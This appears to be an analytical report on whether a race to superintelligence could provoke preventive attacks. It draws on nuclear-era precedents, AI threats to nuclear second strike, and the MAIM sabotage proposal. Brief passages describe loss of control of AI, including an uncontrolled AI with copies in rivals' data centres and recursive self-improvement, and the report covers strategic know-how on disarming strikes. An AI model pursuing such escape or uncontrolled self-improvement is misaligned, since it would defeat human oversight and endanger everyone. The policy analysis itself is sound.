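The most obvious explanation is the shortage of bombs. The United States had nine in 1946, enough to destroy a few cities in the largest country on Earth. Even in May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. But the Office of Net Assessment study points out that the government chose how many bombs to build. Truman could have put more money into production in 1946, and the stockpile grew rapidly when he became alarmed about Berlin in 1948.

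The same reply applies to the Red Army. Soviet troops could have overrun Western Europe, and the Americans had brought most of their own soldiers home, but a government determined to preserve its atomic monopoly would have kept more soldiers there.

Poor intelligence removed the sense of urgency about attacking the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. The Office of Net Assessment study gives ten years as a common estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build one, and they took about four. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the American monopoly ended far sooner than Washington had thought possible. American planners also knew very little about where the Soviet laboratories were.

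The Pentagon study gives moral aversion as the most important reason. Americans objected to starting a war rather than to how it was fought, so this aversion hadn't stopped their bombers from burning most of Japan's large cities in 1945. Most Americans believed that Japan had brought its fate on itself by attacking Pearl Harbor, and they didn't want to do to someone else what Japan had done to them.

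Moral aversion helps explain why the government did so little to make an attack possible, which the other reasons do not explain. But it is easy to have moral objections to an attack that would not have worked. Eisenhower was wondering about preventive war when the official stockpile had passed 1,000 weapons, which suggests that these objections weakened somewhat when an attack looked more realistic. Containment was also an attractive alternative. The diplomat George Kennan thought that Stalin was more cautious than Hitler and that the West could contain him until the Soviet system changed, which turned out to be roughly right.

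The American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because the United States could not have dominated the Soviet Union without consequences it was unwilling to accept. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a first actor that could dominate its rivals would behave. A superintelligence that found every Soviet laboratory and stopped every Soviet tank would have removed all the practical reasons for holding back, leaving only the moral one.

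### Attacks on other people's programmes

The Soviet Union, the United States' rival, did not strike to stop it from building the atomic bomb. The Soviets had no way to attack the laboratories in New Mexico, and the two countries were wartime allies. Stalin instead used spies and built his own bomb.

The Allies attacked Germany's nuclear program without waiting to see whether it would produce a bomb. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor. American bombers hit the plant that November. Fear of a German bomb had also driven the Manhattan Project, but when the war ended, the Allies learned that Germany had not come close to having one.

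#### China, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a grave danger. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01) uses declassified documents to reconstruct his government's response. Officials considered air strikes, sabotage, and raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the nuclear test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China or let the Americans do so, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

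After Kennedy's death, the case for attacking China's nuclear sites weakened. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would only delay the program by a few years. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. It used enriched uranium, not the plutonium American intelligence had expected, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant might have missed the real source of the bomb's fuel.

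The change of president from Kennedy to Johnson may have mattered as much as the analysis. The two men faced nearly the same Chinese nuclear programme but saw different dangers in it. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark has argued that leaders' beliefs about the effects of the spread of nuclear weapons, often formed before they take office, help explain who considers an attack.

Five years later, it was Moscow that sounded out Washington. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Americans made clear that they would not welcome one. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders were preparing to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. If they only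 wanted negotiations, they succeeded, as border talks began in October.

#### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor outside Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack, and even the United States voted in favour. The Office of Net Assessment study contrasts this reaction with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when most countries in the UN debate accepted an American naval blockade meant to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. It suggests that a blockade seemed less violent than bombing, and that the Soviet Union had weakened its own case by lying about the missiles.

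In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources to dispute the long-popular view that the 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor was the model of a successful preventive strike. She found that before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised programme to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave his scientists far more money and staff and told them to work in secret. They had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder, but by 1991 they were close to being able to make a weapon. The war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed then ended the programme.

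So the strike probably slowed Iraq down technically while making it much more determined. We can't know which effect would have mattered more, because the 1991 war interrupted the programme. Defenders of the strike can say that Saddam would have wanted a bomb eventually anyway, and that it was better for him to start from scratch. But that is a weaker claim than the one people used to make, and Iraq's second programme was much harder for outsiders to see.

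In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that appeared to be a reactor of North Korean design. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never tried again. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, which let President Assad pretend that nothing important had happened and spared him the need to retaliate. Syria's case may have turned out differently from Iraq's because Iraq had trained scientists who could start again in other buildings, while Syria seems to have depended on foreign help for a single plant and was in a civil war four years later.

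#### Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and commanders. Nine days later, the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Israel called its attack preemptive, but it was preventive by this report's definitions. In March, American intelligence agencies had said that Iran was not building a bomb, although it had enriched uranium to a level that no other country without nuclear weapons had reached.

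President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment that leaked to the press estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, and the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. International inspectors estimated that just before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which would fit in a few cars and was enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran restricted the inspectors' access afterwards, and months later they still could not say where all the uranium was.

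On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start. The June strikes, whatever damage they did to the centrifuges, had satisfied the two governments for less than nine months. Preventive strikes often damage equipment but leave behind people who know how to rebuild it and now have more reason to, so the attacker has to keep watching and may have to attack again.

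#### What predicts an attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. It compares them with the many pairs of states in which neither happened. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. Governments that felt sufficiently threatened seemed willing to accept serious consequences.

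Positive cases are rare even by a generous count, so adding or removing a few could change the results. Most of the actual attacks took place during wars already under way, such as the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War. The study also groups states that attacked with states that only considered it, and the China case shows how much the two can differ.

If the pattern does carry over, it fits an American government looking at a Chinese project better than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their foreign policies are far apart, so two of the three conditions hold in either case. The third holds only for a Chinese project, because China is autocratic.

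### Germany in 1914

All these attackers were trying to stop one particular weapon, but the political scientist Dale Copeland has described a broader fear of decline. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argued that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a steep and permanent decline relative to its rivals. Germany in 1914 is one of his main examples. It had the best army in Europe, but Russia had far more people and its industry was growing fast. Russia was also enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and was due to finish much of this around 1917. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win.

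Copeland thinks the German government then deliberately brought about the war and made Russia look like the aggressor. Many historians disagree. Fritz Fischer, who also blamed Germany, put more weight on its ambition to dominate Europe than on its fear. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread the responsibility among several governments, none of which fully controlled events. Others think German leaders hoped for a short war between Austria and Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger one.

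The timing of the war is also a problem for Copeland's argument. Moltke had been calling for war since at least 1912, but Germany's rulers went to war only after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. This fits Fearon's view that fear of Russia was not enough to cause the war on its own. That fear was also based on things anyone could count, such as soldiers and miles of railway track.

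### When the target already has the bomb

No country has yet launched a preventive strike to disarm another that had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but it went no further than asking how the United States would react to a strike. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, before North Korea had tested a weapon, but was deterred largely by fear of a war that would devastate Seoul. An attack became riskier still after North Korea's first test in 2006, and none has taken place.

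Nuclear-armed countries have still been attacked. Egypt and Syria invaded territory held by Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor in 1991 and missed. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But in all of these cases the attackers were fighting over territory or were already at war, rather than trying to stop a stronger country from becoming stronger.

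Governments have bombed the nuclear programmes of weaker countries several times, but when they planned to bomb those of equal or stronger ones, they decided against it. Israel, which is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, attacked Iraq and Syria, which had none, and the United States attacked Iran, a far weaker country. This leaves a serious gap in the record, because the argument about superintelligence mostly concerns a rival attacking a leader that is at least its equal. The precedents therefore fit an established first actor trying to keep its monopoly better than they fit a frightened rival, although the United States also chose not to attack to preserve its own nuclear monopoly.

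### How far does the comparison with AI go?

A nuclear programme is hard to mistake for anything else once inspectors or spies get inside, because enrichment plants and reactors have limited uses. Nuclear tests also leave detectable traces, as in 1949, when an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from a Soviet test. A data centre offers no comparable evidence of its purpose, since the same chips could run a chatbot one week and train a dangerous system the next.

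Nuclear programmes were also slow. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, even with excellent spies, and Iran had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades before Israel attacked. Kennedy and Johnson had time to commission studies of a strike on China's nuclear programme, sound out Moscow and change their minds. If an AI project went from impressive to decisive in a few months, a rival government would have time for perhaps one round of such deliberation. It might decide more rashly or fail to decide at all.

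Governments owned and ran the atomic bomb programmes, so an attack on one was clearly an attack on a state. A leading AI project may instead belong to a company with customers and investors around the world, possibly including the attacker's own country. The Osirak raid affected foreign interests on a smaller scale, since France had exported the reactor and a French technician died. Private ownership could make a government more reluctant to strike, but it could also lead one to think that wrecking a company's computers would not count as an act of war.

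The most important difference may be that after August 1945, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did. Russell, Churchill and *NSC 68* proposed different policies, but there was no doubt that the weapon worked. A rival trying to stop superintelligence would have only a forecast, as Stalin did before Hiroshima. He had agents inside the Manhattan Project and was receiving detailed accounts of the bomb's design, yet his own programme remained fairly small. He made it an urgent national priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

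## Would nuclear weapons keep a rival safe anyway?

If China lost the race to superintelligence, it would still have its nuclear warheads, and even a few could destroy the first actor's largest cities. As long as enough warheads could survive any attack, the first actor could not safely destroy China or force it to give up something vital, so China would have less reason to strike early. But if superintelligence was going to make those warheads useless, China would have a very strong reason to act before that happened, because afterward it could no longer threaten nuclear war.

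The leader and the rival here are therefore both nuclear-armed states. Nuclear threats would deter an uncontrolled AI much less, since it would have no cities to lose and might have copies running in the rival's own data centres.

### What a second strike protects

Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He uses the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but which nobody can safely invade. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants. If AI made the American economy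 ten times larger, that alone would not make it safer to invade either country.

Fearon compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than an American president would to remove him.

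Nuclear threats are much less useful when the stakes are lower. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed that the United States would risk its own cities over it. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that a country with AGI could win proxy wars almost at will even if every rival kept its nuclear weapons. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still protect its own territory, but it probably couldn't stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. A nuclear threat would be even less believable against a country that was only getting richer or building solar collectors in space. So a rival whose secure deterrent protected it from conquest would still have reason to fear becoming unimportant.

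### Finding the submarines and launchers

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could remove even this protection. He expects it to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage nuclear forces with swarms of tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, and a lead of months might be. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes a more detailed case that does not depend on superintelligence. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware so cheap by the mid-2030s that a country could afford several such projects at once.

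Submarines are the hardest target because seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are nearly silent, and an American one could be anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had noticed the other.

The United States has tracked missile submarines before. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American targets, and the US Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who said his staff knew where every Soviet missile submarine was. Submarines have since become quieter, and Pimpale thinks the Americans have probably lost this ability.

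He suggests several ways to regain it. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and in clear weather lasers can detect even a stationary one about 200 metres down. Underwater drones could then follow it. None of these methods is good enough alone, so AI would have to combine faint signals from all of them.

The other side could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. China and Russia already keep their submarines near their own coasts, where their navies can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. However, a lake is a much smaller place to search than an ocean.

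Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. China and Russia both have them. An attacker that doesn't know exactly where a launcher is can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, but it has a limited number of them. AI could narrow down the area by searching satellite images and intercepted signals. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that the defender could undo much of this progress with cheap measures, such as putting nets over roads, building decoys and making the trucks drive faster.

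A surprise attack in peacetime would be much easier than one in a crisis because, as Pimpale notes, China and Russia normally keep their launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. But the attacker would need months to prepare, and a rival that learned of the plan could disperse its forces first.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent. Fearon finds this persuasive, but Winter-Levy is less convinced. A computing problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in most practical cases. But an attacker relying on an approximate solution may miss a nuclear submarine.

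### Shooting down whatever survives

A good missile defence would let the attacker miss a few of the rival's missiles. It would have to track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit every warhead in less than half an hour. According to Pimpale, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Even if each miss was independent of the others, it would take six interceptors to have a 99% chance of stopping one warhead, so the whole system could stop about seven.

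The main obstacle to building a bigger missile defense system is the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of a weapon compared with the cost of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this, because engineering and paperwork make up much of the price of aerospace equipment. If an interceptor cost $100,000, a country could afford tens of thousands of them and keep them ready in orbit.

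His example assumes that the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That is reasonable if the rival has no advanced AI, but a rival only seven months behind could soon make its own missiles cheaper. Decoys already cost much less than warheads. The argument therefore depends on a long lead as well as cheap engineering.

Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and attack a port, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a government might smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities in advance, just as smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. This might preserve deterrence, but it would be terrifying to live with, and a country that found one of the bombs might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

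### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could target a rival's ability to order a nuclear strike rather than the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some Chinese, Russian and American bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help here, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software. The most sensitive networks are not connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant whose computers were not connected either. Fearon thinks governments could protect their orders with stricter isolation and secret code tables printed on paper.

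Even a successful attack on the network might only delay retaliation. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would gain the attacker about ten minutes, roughly the time a missile fired from a submarine near the coast would need to reach its target. That could be long enough to destroy many silos, but not submarines the attacker hadn't found. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on the authority to retaliate if an attack cuts off the leadership.

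### Drones

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sneak into a country, find its nuclear weapons and disable them. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 showed that an attacker can smuggle small drones close to nuclear forces. By Ukraine's account, the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and it destroyed only some of the aircraft.

Tiny drones have small batteries, so an attacker would have to bring them close to their targets. They can't carry enough explosive to break through the door of a missile silo, though they might damage antennas, trucks or aircraft. They also can't follow a submarine underwater. The more of them an attacker hides near nuclear bases, the more likely a guard is to find one and raise the alarm. Better robotics could remove some of these limits, but drones look more useful for finishing off an already weakened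 nuclear force than for disarming a country on their own.

### How long would it take, and would anyone notice?

The estimate for submarine detection below is Pimpale's. The other times are much rougher guesses.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Time to build | Could the rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones, software | 2–4 years | The hardware, yes; the software, no |
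| Finding launchers | Radar satellites, software | Months if the satellites exist, otherwise years | The hardware, yes; the software, no |
| Missile defence | Thousands of interceptors on land, perhaps 100,000 in orbit | Several years | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Software and access to closed networks | Possibly months | Only by detecting the intrusion |
| Drone attack | Factories, smuggling routes and hiding places | Possibly a year or two | Only by finding some of them |

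Pimpale estimates that the whole project would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead in AI. A superintelligence might design everything much faster, but engineers would still have to launch the satellites and test the interceptors. The attacker could hide some of the work, for example by disguising radar satellites as part of a commercial internet network, but that would be hard to keep secret for years.

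Software is much easier to hide. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and signals than its analysts can examine, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other countries might not know if AI suddenly made that material far more useful. China's mobile launchers could become vulnerable without China seeing any change.

Cold War governments usually had years to respond to a new threat. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals could lose those years if AI automated military research. In one scenario from an OpenAI paper on international security, military science advances by a century every decade. At that rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, military science would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's planners would have expected at the end of its service life.

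The defender doesn't have to match every invention, though. It could put up nets and build decoys in weeks, while a new class of submarine would take many years. Whether deterrence survives a fast takeoff depends on how well such quick measures can protect the defender's nuclear weapons, and neither side is likely to know this in advance.

### What are the chances of destroying everything?

Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to cut its chance of missing each warhead to about 1 in 20,000.

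If missile defence stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that nothing got through would rise considerably, to about 82%.

But warheads on the same submarine would survive or sink together, and according to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If the rival spread its 200 warheads evenly across ten submarines and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, it would have a 90% chance of sinking all ten. The average number of surviving warheads would still be two, but if one submarine escaped, twenty warheads would survive.

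A mistake could also affect every target at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the rival has secretly found a way to fool the attacker's sensors. If it has, half of its warheads survive; otherwise none do. The average number of survivors is again two, but the attacker now has a 2% chance of facing a hundred warheads. If the failures were independent, the chance of more than seven surviving would be about one in a thousand.

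Correlated failures make both a perfect attack and a disastrous one more likely. A president who refused to lose even one city would find them less frightening, because the risk of any retaliation falls from 87% to 2%, but one who could accept losing one or two cities might find them more frightening. Strategists have argued for decades about whether such losses could be acceptable. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States, but American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as important.

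The attacker also has no good way to tell whether the risk of being fooled is 2% or 20%. It can practise finding its own submarines, but it can't test its sensors against tricks that the rival is keeping secret. If the risk were 20%, even perfectly accurate missiles would give at most an 80% chance of complete success. Missile defence would help only if the same trick didn't fool it too, and the trick might fool both systems if they used the same AI to recognise decoys.

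Correlation can also hurt the rival, because a method that finds one Chinese submarine may find every submarine of the same design. The rival is safest with several kinds of weapon that an attacker would have to defeat in different ways.

### Would anyone take the gamble?

This uncertainty is central to Fearon's argument. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy, and he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI is completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To order a strike, the president would have to risk his own country's largest cities on the AI being right.

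History gives this view some support. Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983 that found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy was also tracking Soviet submarines closely at the time. The United States did not attack, although fear of retaliation was only one of its reasons.

However, a future president might trust AI more than we expect. If the AI had spent two years designing weapons that worked and correctly predicting what rivals would do, the doubts of the president's advisers might begin to sound old-fashioned. A president who thought China was about to build its own superintelligence might also accept a risk that no Cold War president would have.

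Fearon's conclusion applies to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared. He lists many measures a threatened country could take, but it would have to take them in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think deterrence will probably hold, though they admit a very fast takeoff could change this. Goldstein and Salib are less sure whether it will. They point out that nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards and that nobody can hack a warhead directly, but they don't rule out an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders.

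Aschenbrenner's claim seems unlikely to hold for a lead of a few months, because too much of the necessary hardware would not exist yet. It is more plausible for a lead of several years over a rival that failed to adapt. A rival that saw the hardware being built would have time to protect its weapons, but also to attack.

### Acting on a mistaken fear

A rival can become dangerous even if it is wrong about all of this. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do.

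A government that feared for its deterrent would probably start by making its weapons harder to destroy. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, it might build more warheads, put more missiles on mobile launchers, and give launcher crews more authority to fire, so that it could send fewer long-range messages that an enemy might intercept. Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme options. A country could rig its weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to stop them. It could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

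Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, but an automatic system might have treated the warning as real. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

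Horowitz (2026) expects states to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces if they are confident that those forces would survive an attack. A country that fears AI will destroy deterrence could therefore weaken it by using AI dangerously in its own nuclear forces. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the three largest nuclear powers are already upgrading their arsenals to fill perceived gaps in deterrence, though they have many reasons besides AI.

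Uncertainty can also make leaders more careful. Geist thinks AI may be better at deceiving enemies than at finding their weapons, and might act as a "fog of war machine", a phrase Perry World House quotes. Faked satellite images and drones that sound like submarines would make anyone less confident in a first strike. But they would also make it harder for a nervous government to check whether its own weapons were safe.

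It is less clear whether such a government would attack early, because nuclear weapons also protect the leading country. If China launched a nuclear strike on American data centres, it would have to expect one in return, and in the bargaining model, a rival that expects ruinous losses keeps the peace even if it is certain to fall behind. It would more likely threaten war than start one, or choose an attack small enough that the United States might not answer with nuclear weapons. But the United States might mistake a desperate warning for a bluff if China believed its weapons would be useless in two years and the United States knew they wouldn't be.

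## Could a rival stop the leading project in time?

A rival that feared superintelligence but did not want a nuclear war would look for a smaller attack that could still stop the project. The best-known policy proposal based on this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The leader and the rival are again states, usually the United States and China, though the project might belong to a company.

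### How the arrangement would work

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence. China would then face either a country that can dominate it or, if the United States loses control of the system, a superintelligence that nobody controls. Either outcome endangers China's survival, so it has a reason to act even if it trusts American intentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the leader's own allies would have reason to worry, because an alliance would not protect them from an uncontrolled AI. But a government that takes loss of control seriously should also fear its own project, since China would not be safe if it wrecked the American system and then lost control of a Chinese one.

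A rival would probably escalate in steps, starting with espionage to find out how far the project had got. It could then try covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step would be broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the leader a chance to back down at each step. Delaney's version of this sequence also includes assassinations and ends with nuclear weapons, and he thinks the likelihood of China using each method falls steeply as the methods become more severe.

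Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep this stable. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let inspectors confirm that a site was only running a chatbot. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying large data centres would be slow and costly anyway. The idea is that if these projects stay open to attack, neither side has to attack now, because it could still stop the other next month.

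### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, such as prosecuting shoplifters, from deterrence by denial, such as locking up the whisky they might steal. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment, because a country that launches its missiles expects to lose its own cities. MAIM relies mainly on denial, because rivals threaten to disable the project before anyone can use it.

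In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence dependable. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to hit back. They think all seven are missing or doubtful for AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies the standards of retaliation to prevention. A saboteur is not responding to an attack, so it does not need weapons that could survive one. Identifying the saboteur may not matter either, since a government whose project keeps failing has a reason to reconsider even if it cannot name the culprit. This answers the objection for some of the seven features, but prevention still needs a clear trigger, good intelligence about the other side and an attack that works. It may need them more than retaliation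 does, because the saboteur has to act on a forecast.

The political scientist Michael Mazarr objects to the comparison for another reason. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could get away with striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to remain able and willing to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can verify what the others are building, and don't claim that it would last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, because the strikes of June 2025 satisfied Washington only briefly.

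### Can rivals see the threshold coming?

To act in time, a rival has to know that the project is close to success. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why this would be hard. Satellite images can show data centres but not a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less money and hardware than leading American models needed, and senior American officials admitted that it had surprised them. Progress could also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Finally, it is hard to spy on a project closely without seeming to steal from it, so monitoring could itself start a confrontation.

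The leader might also lie. A government that expects sabotage has a good reason to spread rumours that its latest model is a disappointment.

A rival might miss a breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose a government makes 1,000 assessments of foreign projects, and in 50 of them the project is near the threshold. If its analysts raise the alarm in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, they will be right 45 times and wrong 95 times, so about two in three alarms will be false. If they raised it in only 1% of the harmless cases, more than four in five alarms would be correct.

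In the earlier bargaining example, the rival had to be about 48% sure of the danger before it went to war, so a one-in-three chance would not have been enough. It might be enough for a cyberattack, which would harm the rival much less than a war would. The less harmful rungs of the ladder are therefore the ones a government is most likely to use by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would watch each other's projects anyway, and that MAIM at least gives them reasons to talk and to allow inspections. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it doesn't help a rival decide how to respond to a report it can't confirm.

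They argue more convincingly that the rival in the usual scenario would know quite a lot about the leading project. Security at most leading laboratories is lax, and intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology. Arnold agrees that spying is probably easier for China, because American companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. The American government would know much less about a secret Chinese project.

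### Is there a line to defend?

Even a well-informed rival has to decide how much progress is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the limit at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become enormous, and also a likely way to lose control of the AI systems.

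David Abecassis disputes this choice of line in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a threat deters only if the leader must cross the line to get what it wants, and the rival can monitor the line and explain where it is. A recursion is about the last point at which a rival could act. A company might already have thousands of AI agents writing ordinary software, and could switch them to AI research without building anything new. If the recursion then took only weeks, the rival might not notice until it was over.

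The leader could also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. With each new model, AI agents can take over a little more of the work of building AI, so the leader could eventually cross the line without giving rivals an obvious moment to object.

Drawing the line earlier is difficult too, at least if the line depends on what a model can do. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended this. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to guess at all of this from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis points out that the rival would be threatening to punish something it could not detect without those inspections.

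Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also change behaviour without defining the word. If talks fail to make the line clear, rivals can use a mild early attack to warn the leader that it has gone too far. But they admit that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

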